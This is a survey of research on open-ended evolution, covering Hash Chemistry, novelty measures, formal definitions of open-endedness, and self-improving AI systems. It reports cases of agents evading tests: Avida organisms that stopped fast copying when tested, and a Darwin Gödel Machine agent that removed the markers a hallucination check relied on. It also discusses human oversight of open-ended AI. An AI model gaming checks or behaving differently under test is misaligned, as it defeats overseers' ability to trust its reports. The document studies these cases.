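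Novelty search needs a description of behaviour that fits every individual. Such a description is hard to design when individuals can combine into larger units, because a measure designed for single particles may make no sense for a group of fifty. *Cardinality Leap for Open-Ended Evolution* (Sayama, 2018) avoids the problem with a hash function, which gives any list of particles a fixed but apparently random number.

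Sayama wanted groups to count as individuals because any finite set of possibilities eventually runs out. A set of 1,000 particle types can form 500,500 different pairs and about 167 million different groups of three. If groups can be any size, the number of possible groups is infinite. He calls this step from a finite set to an infinite one a "cardinality leap".

In the original Hash Chemistry, particles drift around a square. The program repeatedly picks a random group of neighbouring particles, sorts their types into a list, and hashes the list. It divides the last five digits of the result by 100,000 to get a score f between 0 and 1. It deletes the group with probability 1 − f, and adds a copy of the group with probability f · (1 − N/100), where N is the number of particles in the neighbourhood.

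Suppose the hash of a pair with types 7 and 212 ends in 17365, and 20 particles are nearby. The pair's score is about 0.17, so it has an 83 per cent chance of dying and a 14 per cent chance of being copied. A particle of type 640 then drifts close enough to join, which makes 21 particles nearby, and the hash of all three ends in 91204. The group's chance of dying falls to 9 per cent, and its chance of being copied rises to 72 per cent. Nothing about the three types explains the improvement. Although the score of any particular group can be calculated, the only way to find out which groups will score well is to try them.

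Sayama analysed 50 runs of 2,000 steps. All 1,000 single types appeared early, but the number of different groups that had copied themselves kept rising almost linearly. The average size of groups involved in copying also grew slowly, from about 3.4 particles at step 100 to 4.3 at step 2,000, according to the fitted curve. In control runs, the program drew a new random score every time it assessed a group, so a good group could not pass on its advantage. All of these populations died out within a few hundred steps, compared with about 23 per cent of those in the main experiment.

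The controls are good evidence that selection was preserving high-scoring groups. But they don't show that adaptation continued for as long as new groups appeared. There are about 42 billion possible groups of four, so almost any group of four that forms during a run will be new, whether or not it is better than earlier ones.

Sayama thinks evolution kept finding slightly higher scores among larger groups. But his scores have only 100,000 possible values, so about five of the possible pairs should already have the highest score. The best scores in his runs came close to 1 early on, which left very little room for improvement.

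A more finely graded score would not remove the problem, because a hash function gives unrelated scores to groups that differ by even one particle. Evolution therefore cannot build on a good group by small steps. In the simplest case, where every variant gets an independent random score, n tries produce about ln n + 0.58 new records on average. That is about 14 records in a million tries and 21 in a billion, so improvements become rarer even though new variants keep arriving at the same rate.

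### The minimal models of July 2026

Sayama's later models kept the hash function but changed how groups compete. *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System* (2024) removed space, which made the program much faster and produced far stronger growth in group size. But Horiguchi and Sayama, who reviewed the whole family of models in July 2026, say that selection in this version is so strong that it reduces diversity. A version on a grid, without clearly defined individuals, showed no meaningful adaptation. Structural Cellular Hash Chemistry, in which connected patches of cells compete, was the first to combine growth with diversity.

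Horiguchi and Sayama also ran the patch model for 20,000 steps instead of 2,000, with a different hash function. On grids up to about 300 cells wide, the average patch stayed at two or three cells, which weakens the earlier claim that patches grow without bound. But the number of different patches kept rising, so novelty continued with little growth in average patch size, the measure of complexity used here.

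On wider grids, 320 to 400 cells across, a single patch took over in 50 to 70 per cent of runs, and the largest patches contained tens of thousands of cells. This happens because the program picks two filled cells at random and makes the patches they belong to compete, so larger patches get more chances to be copied, whatever their score. A patch that occupies 1 per cent of the filled cells takes part in about 2 per cent of the contests. On small grids, the edges usually stop a patch's growth before it can benefit. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges, a patch took over in 29 of 30 runs, including nearly all of those on small grids, and filled about 65 per cent of the space.

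During these takeovers, the average size of patches tended to rise as their average hash score fell. The patches were adapting to hold space, which the hash function doesn't reward. However, the result was one dominant patch instead of a continuing series of new kinds.

Another change gave selection a more lasting effect. The program picked the winner of some contests by hashing the two patches together. A patch could then beat one opponent and lose to another, as in rock-paper-scissors, so none was best against all the others. Runs produced the greatest number of different patches when about 40 per cent of contests worked this way. When every contest did, the patches stayed small and simple, apparently because no patch had a consistent advantage to build on.

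A fixed hash score therefore produces adaptation, but late in a run most of what continues is change rather than adaptation. Selection lasts longer when success also depends on the other patches. Even then, a winning patch has not gained a new ability the way Tierra's parasites did, because its contents only affect the score and take up space.

### Using a trained judge

Horiguchi and Sayama see the hash function as a stand-in for any evaluator that can score things of every size, and suggest that a large language model could replace it. They cite Suzuki and Arita, who evolved words by asking a language model which of two words was stronger. Unlike a hash function, such a model tends to give similar things similar scores, so small improvements can accumulate. Its scores also reflect what people have written about.

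OMNI (2024), whose authors include Lehman and Stanley, uses a language model to pick tasks that would be interesting for a learning agent to learn next, given what it can already do. The name stands for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness". The method addresses a weakness of novelty search, which measures how far apart two behaviours are but not whether the difference matters.

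ASAL (2025), the automated search for artificial life, applies a similar idea to simulations. It tries different rules and starting conditions, and a model trained on images and text scores the results. The designer doesn't have to describe a lifelike pattern, but the model can compare patterns only by features it learned from its training data.

Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Many Worlds*, combined a trained model with novelty search. They worked with Petri Dish neural cellular automata, in which several small neural networks compete for cells on a grid and keep learning how to occupy more of it. These worlds often freeze, dissolve into noise or end with one network in control. Berdica and colleagues therefore evolved a population of 30 worlds and gave each a score with two parts:

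- Novelty compared with the past. The program describes each world by each network's average share of the living mass, how much that share varies and how quickly it changes, with further figures for the background and the grid as a whole. With three networks this gives 14 numbers. The score is the average distance to the eight nearest descriptions in an archive, as in novelty search.
- Visual difference from the present population. An image model called DINOv2 turns each picture of the grid into a list of numbers. The program measures how far these lie from the numbers for the other 29 worlds at the same moment, takes the median, and averages it over the run.

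Every five rounds, the program replaced the lowest-scoring quarter of the worlds with altered copies of high-scoring ones. Over 500 rounds, the average score first fell and then rose steadily. Berdica and colleagues found rotating spirals, moving shapes they compared to amoebas, and clusters that sent out groups of cells to colonise distant areas. Worlds with the original settings produced mostly noise, and a random search through the settings found regular cycles.

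The rising score is weak evidence of open-endedness, because the program selected for it. The archive also has a fixed capacity and drops its oldest entries, so a behaviour that disappeared long ago can count as new again. On a separate measure, which is low for both uniform patterns and random noise, the worlds averaged about 0.21 and stayed roughly level. This suggests the method maintained complexity without increasing it. Berdica and colleagues acknowledge that DINOv2 may introduce human biases from the natural images used to train it.

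A network can instead learn its descriptions from the simulation. Lorantos and Spector (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, used one that compresses patterns from Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life, into short lists of numbers. They rewarded patterns for being stable, for differing from the average, and for lying in sparsely populated regions of the space these numbers define. Compared with rewarding stability alone, this increased the variety of the final patterns by only 0.9 per cent over 50 trials of each method. They measured variety as spread in the same learned space that the rewards used, so the gain doesn't show that a different observer would see more variety.

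### A formula instead of a judge

A trained model's idea of what is interesting is hard to inspect. Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, proposed an explicit formula instead. Their program divides a run into short windows of time and measures how differently the parts of the system move in each. This gives a series of numbers h. The program then averages h over longer and longer blocks of time and measures how much each step changes it. If the blocks double in length each time, and leaving out a small constant in the denominator, the score is the average over block lengths r of

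‖hᵣ − h₂ᵣ‖² / ‖hᵣ‖²

where hᵣ is the series averaged over blocks of r windows, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares.

Suppose that the differences in movement over four windows are 0, 0, 4 and 4. Averaging neighbouring pairs changes nothing, so the first step contributes 0. Averaging all four turns the series into 2, 2, 2 and 2. The squared changes add up to 16 and the squares of the original values to 32, so this step contributes 16/32, or 0.5. The score is the average of the two steps, 0.25. A constant series of 2, 2, 2 and 2 scores 0, because averaging doesn't change it. The formula therefore gives higher scores to differences in movement that develop over time than to those that stay the same.

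Tests on artificial examples confirmed this. Two groups of particles that moved at different but constant speeds scored low, while a blob that split into separately moving groups scored highest. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues also used the formula to search for high-scoring settings in three kinds of simulation. The evolved settings scored higher than comparable random ones in 9 of 10 groups of runs in Flow-Lenia and in all 7 in a particle simulation. These results show that evolution can raise the score, but not that a higher score means more new kinds.

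Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers restarted Flow-Lenia several times from the same moment with different random events. In all ten independent runs, the futures diverged more when the parts of the system were moving more differently at that moment. The researchers measured the divergence by using a trained image model to compare pictures of the futures, as ASAL does, so the test of the formula still relies on the kind of trained model that the formula replaces in the search.

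They did not compare their method directly with ASAL. They had planned to test whether their formula and methods based on neural networks produced similar ecological richness, but found no way to measure this within the study. The 2026 results therefore don't show whether an explicit formula or a trained judge finds more new kinds. In both cases, selection raised the score the researchers had chosen.

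### Describing a measure instead of a target

Lorantos and Spector say that their method encourages exploration "without restricting the scope of emergent behaviors". If so, designers would no longer need to anticipate what they want. But they arguably still have to anticipate something, because they now describe a measure instead of a target. Each method fixes something before the run, and most can miss a new kind as a result.

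| Method | What the designer fixes | A new kind it could overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal criterion in Chromaria | The planting task and its strictness | Creatures that help others plant but never plant themselves |
| Novelty search in a maze | Final position as the description of behaviour | A new way of moving that ends in a familiar place |
| Hash score | The units and how they combine and compete | None in particular, as it scores all kinds alike |
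| Trained image model | The model, and so the features it learned | A difference that doesn't show in the picture |
| Multi-scale path divergence | Differences in movement over time | A division of labour that stays constant |

The objection is correct, but describing a measure usually takes much less foresight than describing a new kind, because a measure specifies how things may differ without specifying which differences will appear. Lenski and colleagues had to define EQU, whereas the designers of the maze experiment needed only two coordinates and didn't have to know the route to the exit. Novelty search can also reward a robot for reaching a place that the designers never considered.

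A narrow measure of behaviour, such as a robot's final position, misses most new kinds and eventually runs out of new values. A broader measure, such as the robot's complete path, misses less but also counts trivial differences. A robot that steers at random follows a new path every time, so a score based on complete paths could reward it indefinitely. Two ways to try to avoid this are to use trained judges, which apply human ideas of what matters, and to require that novelty also be learnable, as a 2024 definition of open-endedness does. The hash function needs the least foresight because it doesn't describe any kind of behaviour, but for the same reason it cannot favour an interesting new kind over an uninteresting one.

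The minimal criterion withstands the objection better than the other methods do. Its designer describes what every organism must do, but the organisms can keep changing how they do it. In Chromaria, each new body gives later creatures something else to match, without any change to the rule. According to Soros and Stanley, life on Earth has also had a single criterion throughout, to make a working copy of oneself, and it has still produced trees and giraffes. A fixed criterion therefore need not be an obstacle to open-ended evolution. The number of different ways to meet it matters more, and in Chromaria these are all forms of matching colours on a flat surface.

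## Open-endedness judged by an observer's predictions

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose calling a system open-ended, for a particular observer, if its outputs are both novel and learnable. They are novel if outputs further ahead keep getting harder to predict from what the observer knows now, and learnable if each output gets easier to predict as the observer sees more of the sequence. A robot that steers at random keeps following new paths, but it isn't open-ended under this definition because studying those paths doesn't help anyone predict the next one.

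The observer can be a person or a program. Unlike the test of surprise, the definition needs only predictions and a way to score their errors.

A system S produces outputs X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. After seeing the first t of them, the observer O uses a statistical model to predict a later output, X_T. A loss function ℓ scores the prediction against the actual output, and ℓ(t, T) is the resulting error. E[ℓ(t, T)] is the expected error, which an experimenter could estimate by averaging over many identical copies of the system. The two conditions are:

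- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

For novelty, the observer predicts further ahead with the same knowledge, while for learnability it predicts the same output after seeing more history. The expected errors in this table are invented.

| Outputs seen so far | Error for output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
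|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | – | – | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 3 |

The errors decrease down each column, as learnability requires. In the top row, output 4 is easier to predict than output 3, but this is consistent with novelty because output 5 is harder to predict than both. If the pattern continued forever, the system would be open-ended for this observer.

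Random noise on a television screen fails the novelty condition. Every frame comes from the same distribution, so an observer who stops learning at any point has the same expected error on all later frames. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that switches to an arbitrary new distribution from time to time. Each new distribution may be novel, but the earlier ones don't help the observer predict the next, so the sequence is not learnable.

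The repeating sequence 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 fails for a different reason. Once the observer has recognised the pattern, the prediction errors stay at zero, so they neither rise nor fall. Any deterministic program with limited memory eventually repeats itself, so an observer who can recognise its cycle will eventually predict it without error.

A growing body of mathematics is a much better candidate for open-endedness. A student who knows only arithmetic could guess little about algebra and even less about calculus, but learning algebra would help with calculus. But learnability, taken literally, requires every new result to improve the student's predictions of every later one, and a theorem about knots may not help predict results about prime numbers. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which additional history only has to improve predictions with high probability.

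### Foresight from a fixed date

By this definition, a system is open-ended for its designer only if the designer's forecasts get worse for some outputs further ahead, however good those forecasts are when the system starts.

This rules out only the ability to predict ever later outputs from a fixed date without losing accuracy. Suppose the expected error is always T − t, the number of steps between the last output seen and the one predicted. Both conditions then hold. The designer's expected error for the hundredth output is 99 after seeing one output and 1 after seeing 99. The expected error for the next output is 1 at every stage, so the designer never gets worse at predicting one step ahead. In the invented table, the errors for the next output are 2, 3, 2 and 3, which also show no upward trend.

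The errors don't have to become large either. If the expected error is 1 − 2^(−(T−t)), it rises as T − t grows but always stays below 1. A system can therefore meet the definition while the designer's long-range forecasts remain useful.

The result also depends on what the designer is trying to predict. Lenski's bacteria, for example, would look much more predictable under a loss function that scores only their fitness than under one that also scores what they can eat.

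### Slower and less informed observers

AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level partly by playing against itself, shows how much a system's open-endedness depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues treat the successive versions of the program during training as its outputs. AlphaGo is open-ended for expert players because they find these versions novel and can learn from them. The versions win with moves that a professional would seldom make, and experts who study the program's play get better results against it.

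An observer who already knew a perfect strategy and predicted only how often each version would win against it would find no version novel. For an average player, the program becomes novel earlier in training, but eventually its style is so unfamiliar that the player cannot work out how to learn from it. It then stops being open-ended for that player, although nothing about the program has changed.

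How long a system seems open-ended also depends on the observer's memory and learning speed. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in a suitable order may find them novel and learnable for a long time, and a reader who knows less at the start has more to be surprised by. But the articles stop being learnable sooner for a reader who forgets or learns slowly. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find an article on the chain rule harder to follow, so having read more articles no longer helps. A slow reader will fall behind if articles arrive faster than they can study them.

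Because the verdict changes with the observer, critics could object that it is not a fact about the system. Hughes and colleagues reply that it becomes objective once someone has fixed the observer. The reply works for the same reason that speed, though relative, has a definite value once a reference point is chosen. With the observer fixed, researchers can prove theorems about open-endedness or run experiments, for example by asking people to predict the next output or by using a language model as the judge. As with Banzhaf and colleagues' models, a fair comparison of two systems needs the same observer for both.

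They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if their predictions come to resemble Solomonoff induction. This is an idealised method that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly. The agreement might also be unwelcome, because such an observer eventually predicts almost perfectly the next output of any deterministic program, including a run of Tierra.

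### Human understanding and safety

Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, and that when its safety is at stake, open-endedness should be judged primarily from a human observer's perspective. An AI with a better memory than ours might find its own outputs novel and learnable long after people had stopped learning from them. It would then no longer be open-ended for people, and they could not oversee it in an informed way.

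They therefore want systems that "bring human observers along", either by explaining their outputs or by being designed to teach. Guiding these systems is a separate problem, because open-ended systems often have no clear objective to adjust. A good system would also have to point out unexpected and possibly important outputs to its users, who would not know to look for them.

An observer may find a system learnable without understanding it well enough to oversee it. A chemist, for example, might learn to predict what sort of molecule a program will propose next without knowing which of the molecules are toxic. A system that people stop learning from no longer counts as open-ended, but that doesn't make it less dangerous.

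Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) apply the same definition to safety testing in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They define the estimated risk of a future output as the harm an observer expects from it, given what the observer knows at time t. An output is acceptably safe if this risk is no higher than a chosen threshold. As novelty accumulates, later outputs may no longer resemble those already judged safe, so they want oversight to continue and adapt for as long as the system runs. Learnability supports this oversight because the observer's predictions of a given output improve as it gets closer in time.

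Their formula for a failed safety test calculates the risk of both the safe output and the later, dangerous one from the same knowledge at time t. Taken literally, it describes an overseer who can already tell that a later output will be too risky, so it misses the harder case of harm the overseer doesn't expect. Unpredictable outputs also aren't necessarily harmful, since a program could write ever more surprising poems without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues accept that whether outputs agree with human values can't be judged from novelty and learnability alone.

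### Claims that no finite run can confirm

Novelty and learnability both cover every future output, so no finite run can confirm either. A run can count against learnability if an output becomes harder to predict after the observer has seen more of the history, but no finite run can rule out novelty, because a more surprising output may still come later.

Hughes and colleagues deal with this by giving the observer a time horizon and calling a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions within that horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks. They give it a horizon of about a month because it kept acquiring new abilities for about that long in training before novelty began to level off. A horizon makes the claim testable, but the novelty condition then needs a looser reading, because the last output within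 any horizon is not followed by another that could be harder to predict. In practice, the observer's prediction errors need only keep rising until near the end of the horizon.

Anyone who claims that a system meets the definition therefore needs to state the period the claim covers. *ROTATE* (2025) describes a way to train agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners and argues that the method satisfies the definition. A training run could support this claim only for the length of the run.

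There may also be a physical reason to give up the unlimited version. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), a mathematical account of open-ended intelligence, points out that every physical system is finite, so none can produce novelty without limit on its own. Either the novelty ends or some of it comes from outside the system, as some did for a time in Adams and colleagues' cellular automata.

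### Novel, learnable and trivial

The definition excludes noise when each output is independent of the others, but not when the effects of chance accumulate. For example, a robot in an endless corridor could toss a coin every second to decide whether to move one metre left or right. The best guess about its future position is its present one. The average squared error of this guess, in square metres, equals the number of seconds ahead, or T − t. This error grows for more distant times and shrinks with each new observation, so the robot meets both conditions.

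The definition doesn't require unlimited space either. Suppose a lamp has a 10 per cent chance each second of switching on if it is off, or off if it is on. If an observer predicts that the lamp will stay as it is, the chance of being wrong is 10 per cent for the next second, 18 per cent for the one after, and 24.4 per cent for the one after that. The chance keeps rising towards 50 per cent but never reaches it, and a more recent look at the lamp always improves the prediction. The lamp therefore literally meets the definition of open-endedness, even though it has only two states. A population that changes only by random drift, like the neutral shadows used to detect adaptation, can meet the conditions in the same way.

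Hughes and colleagues could reply that the observer's loss function determines what is interesting, so an observer with no interest in lamps can choose a loss that ignores them. However, they also require the observer to choose the loss without any knowledge of the system, because otherwise an observer could ignore the real outputs and score invented ones. The observer must therefore decide beforehand which features matter, and may leave out one that becomes important later.

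The other reply uses their suggestion that experimenters subtract an estimate of the error due to chance. This would exclude the robot and the lamp, because only chance makes them unpredictable. But random mutations also make distant evolutionary outcomes hard to predict, so the subtraction could remove some of the novelty researchers want to measure.

Ren (2026), in *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable*, met a related problem when applying a similar idea to single images. The observer was a small neural network trained to reconstruct handwritten digits. Ren measured its error on an image before and after it trained briefly on that image alone. Familiar digits had a low error before this training. Korean and Greek characters had a higher initial error, which fell quickly. Digits mixed with noise had a similar initial error to these characters, but it fell much less.

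The fall in error therefore separated unfamiliar structure from noise in these cases. On its own, however, it scored very noisy images too highly because their initial error was so high. Ren had to add a preferred range for the initial error and a penalty for images that the network still reconstructed badly after training. Scoring the fall as a share of the initial error did not solve the problem, because it favoured familiar digits. Ren did not test whether people would consider the high-scoring images creative.

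### Information needed to keep improving

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, raise a different objection, that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. In June 2026 they proposed a definition based on whether continued improvement requires a continuing supply of useful information.

It applies to bandits, simple learning problems named after slot machines. At each step, an agent chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on the action, on chance and on an unknown quantity θ. This θ represents what the agent's designer does not know about the environment at the start. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs to choose an action with an expected reward of at least ρ:

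B(ρ) = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A such that E[r(θ, A)] ≥ ρ

Here A is the chosen action, r(θ, A) is its average reward, and "inf" means the lowest value that the choices can reach or approach. I(θ; A) is the mutual information, which measures how much the choice of action reveals about θ.

Suppose a prize worth 1 is in one of eight boxes, each equally likely to hold it. Choosing at random requires no information and has an expected reward of 1/8. Guaranteeing a win requires three bits, enough to identify one box out of eight. Information beyond three bits cannot raise the reward.

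If ρₜ is the agent's expected reward at step t, its average bit-equivalent over T steps is

B̄(T) = (1/T) · Σ B(ρₜ)

An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T, meaning that B̄(T) ≥ cT for some constant c > 0 and all sufficiently large T. The information needed to achieve the agent's level of reward then keeps growing at a rate that does not fall to zero.

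Unlimited reward is not enough to meet this condition. If the reward is whatever number the agent types in, it has no limit, but earning more requires no information. An infinite choice of actions is not enough either. With infinitely many slot machines whose average payouts are drawn independently from the same bell curve, there is always a better machine to find, with no limit on how good it could be. But after T steps, the agent has tried at most T machines, and identifying the best of them takes at most log₂ T bits. This limit is about 20 bits after a million steps and 30 after a billion, so it grows far more slowly than in proportion to T.

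Zhu and Van Roy give an example that qualifies, the insatiable linear bandit. It amounts to an infinite row of switches. At each step the agent turns on any finite number of them and observes only the total reward, with random noise. Switch i contributes θᵢ when it is on. The values come independently from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16 per cent of the switches are worth turning on.

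An agent that knew the values of the first 1,000 switches could expect a reward of about 83. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least two nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so an expected reward of 83 requires at least 240 bits. This minimum grows in proportion to the expected reward, and there are always more switches to learn about.

Thompson sampling, a standard learning method, fails here. It draws a plausible value for everything unknown and acts as if the draw were true, but in any such draw infinitely many untried switches look worth turning on. An agent restricted to the first M switches avoids this problem, but its average bit-equivalent can never exceed M bits. Zhu and Van Roy instead divide time into periods that double in length and let the number of switches under consideration grow with them. They prove that this agent achieves proportional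 growth and that no agent can do better than a proportional rate.

An environment can be open-ended even if its reward is bounded. In a variant, Zhu and Van Roy pass the total through a curve that keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Each time the agent's reward gets ten times closer to 1, as when it goes from 0.99 to 0.999 and then to 0.9999, the minimum information that they prove necessary rises by about 4.6 nats. The agent therefore needs a steady supply of information to keep improving at this rate, even when there is almost no reward left to gain.

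This definition doesn't count random wandering as progress, because wandering doesn't by itself raise an agent's reward. But it still allows trivial discoveries. Every switch works like the last, so the agent's discoveries are all exploratory novelty in Taylor's sense, and Banzhaf and colleagues would not count them towards open-endedness. The designer can predict that each discovery will be "another switch worth turning on" and how common such switches will be, but not which ones they are.

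The theory covers only bandit problems, in which the agent's actions don't change the environment. It therefore doesn't yet apply to evolving organisms that create new opportunities for one another. Zhu and Van Roy's agent also needs its designer to set a schedule for how many switches to consider, and they admit that this requirement may make such agents fragile in practice.

The definition still depends on an observer, because whether θ is unknown depends on what the designer knows. A designer who already knew the value of every switch would need no further information to choose the right ones, and for that designer the same row of switches would not be open-ended.

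## Foreseeing new behaviour in learning systems and AI agents

People who train or evolve systems for practical use seldom know beforehand which of a system's options will succeed, and sometimes they don't know what kinds of behaviour the system allows.

### Surprises before language models

Joel Lehman and many colleagues collected examples of surprising results in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Researchers seldom publish such stories because they usually fix the bug or change the experiment, then report only the final results.

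In one university class, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row against one another on an unlimited board. An evolved program won many games by placing a piece extremely far away. Opposing programs ran out of memory while enlarging their stored copy of the board to include the piece, so they crashed and forfeited the game.

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to prevent his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Copying became faster anyway, because the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test environment's inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble those of the main environment. Some organisms evolved to use their faster copying only at random, so a share of them still passed the test.

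The rules allowed both behaviours, but nobody had described or predicted either. Ofria had described fast copying, and his test detected it, but he had not thought of fast copying that stops during a test.

Learning systems produce similar cases. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had simulated hiders and seekers play against each other in a space with movable boxes and ramps. The agents learned through reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The hiders earned a point when all of them were hidden from the seekers and lost one otherwise, and the seekers' rewards were the reverse. Neither side earned anything for using objects.

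Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. After about 380 million games, the seekers began to move boxes around while standing on them, which let them see over the walls. Baker and colleagues called this "box surfing". It worked because the simulated physics let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the floor.

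The designers had put ramps and boxes in the game, so they already had the concepts of climbing a ramp and hiding behind a box. But OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies, so box surfing was anticipated only in the sense that the rules allowed it. The series of strategies also had only six stages, the last of them a defence against surfing.

### Language models as a source of variation

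Random mutation uses no information about what a program is for, whereas a language model trained on a vast amount of human text and code can propose changes that a programmer might try.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, released in 2025, uses such changes in place of random mutations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution to a problem. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct, high-ranking programs return to the database, and the system also sorts programs by properties such as length and complexity to preserve variety.

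DeepMind's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best. As with EQU in Avida, the goal, here to use fewer multiplications, was described in advance, but the steps for reaching it were not. The result is exploratory novelty, however valuable, because a better program for a stated problem fits the model that the user started with.

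Users do not always know the right goal at the start. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which rewards would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. They understood some details of what they wanted only when they saw the early results. A finished evaluator can therefore make it seem that its designers foresaw more than they did.

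The Darwin Gödel Machine applies evolution to programs that write programs. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with testing. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that controls how the model uses tools. It picks an agent from an archive and has it modify its own code. It then tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it still works. Because the archive keeps more than the current best agent, a mediocre agent can later have a successful descendant.

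After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The agents gained finer control over viewing and editing files, and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing among them. These additions are at most expansive novelty, because they add parts to the description of the agent, but the parts are of kinds software engineers already knew.

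The designers fixed the language model, the tests, and the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. A safeguard written in advance can fail here, as one did in Avida. In one experiment, the designers wanted agents to make fewer false claims of having used a tool, so they wrote a check for such claims. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers the check relied on, although its instructions forbade this.

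Later systems can change more of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by the performance of its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds tools for itself while it works on a problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls two others, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, "fully open-ended" because they can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. That removes one restriction, but neither this ability nor a higher score on a set of tasks shows that new kinds of behaviour will keep appearing.

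### An arms race in Core War

A fixed set of tasks gives evolution a stopping point. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a goal that changes with every success. Their setting was Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells. As in Tierra, the memory holds both code and data. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, and a warrior loses when it can no longer execute valid instructions.

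The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and altered the warriors. A battle between N warriors distributes N points evenly over its duration, and the warriors still alive at each moment share the points for that moment. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, the winner gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. The designers fixed this rule and two measures of behaviour: how many parallel processes a warrior starts and how much memory it touches. The program divides these two measures into a grid and keeps the best warrior in each cell, so weak but unusual warriors can survive as starting points for others.

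Kumar and colleagues began with fixed opponents, 294 warriors written by people. Without evolution, a single warrior from the language model beat 1.7 per cent of them. The researchers then evolved a separate warrior against each human-written one for 1,000 steps. Together, these specialists beat 89 per cent of the human-written warriors and beat or tied 96 per cent. But each specialist had adapted to one opponent, and on average it beat or tied only 28 per cent.

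In the main experiment, each new warrior had to beat the winners of earlier rounds. Kumar and colleagues ran the experiment 96 times from different starting warriors, and tested the evolved warriors against 317 human-written ones not used in the evolution. Warriors became better all-rounders over the rounds. Their results against the human-written warriors also became more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before.

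The designers had reason to expect change to slow down within a run, because adding an eleventh earlier winner to a warrior's opponents alters its situation much less than adding the second did. But they describe the similarity between separate runs as "largely unexpected" and compare it to the independent evolution of eyes. This convergence is weak and visible only when they pool many runs, and their fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

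This is poor evidence of open-endedness as Banzhaf and colleagues define it. One evolved warrior combined copying itself with scattering harmful instructions through memory, but Core War players already used both strategies. The novelty was therefore exploratory, and the variety across runs was shrinking. A changing goal kept the warriors adapting but did not produce a continuing series of new kinds.

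Kumar and colleagues also tried to predict from a warrior's code alone how well it would perform against a wide range of opponents. They used a text model to turn each program into a list of numbers, then fitted a linear formula relating those numbers to the warriors' scores. On warriors it had not been fitted to, the formula accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation in scores. That is a lot, given that each score comes from 317 simulated battles of 80,000 steps and that small changes in code can reverse the outcome of a battle. They suggest that such formulas might challenge the view that only a full simulation can predict a complex system. However, fitting the formula still required thousands of simulated battles, and it predicts average performance rather than the course of any battle.

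### Novelty without accumulation

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, gives language-model agents no task. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, where they must find food to survive and can live for at most 100 steps. They can move, talk to nearby agents, give or take energy, and reproduce. They can also leave notes, which the paper calls artefacts, that others can read, copy or change. Each agent's personality is a list of numbers for traits such as openness and dominance, which its offspring inherit with random changes.

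The agents' language model does not learn during a run, so knowledge can accumulate only in the notes. The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. Besides the core version, they gave agents a longer memory, no personality, no motivation beyond the rules of the world, or encouragement to be creative. In the other versions, notes required energy, agents could not see notes once written, or food was plentiful and memory longer.

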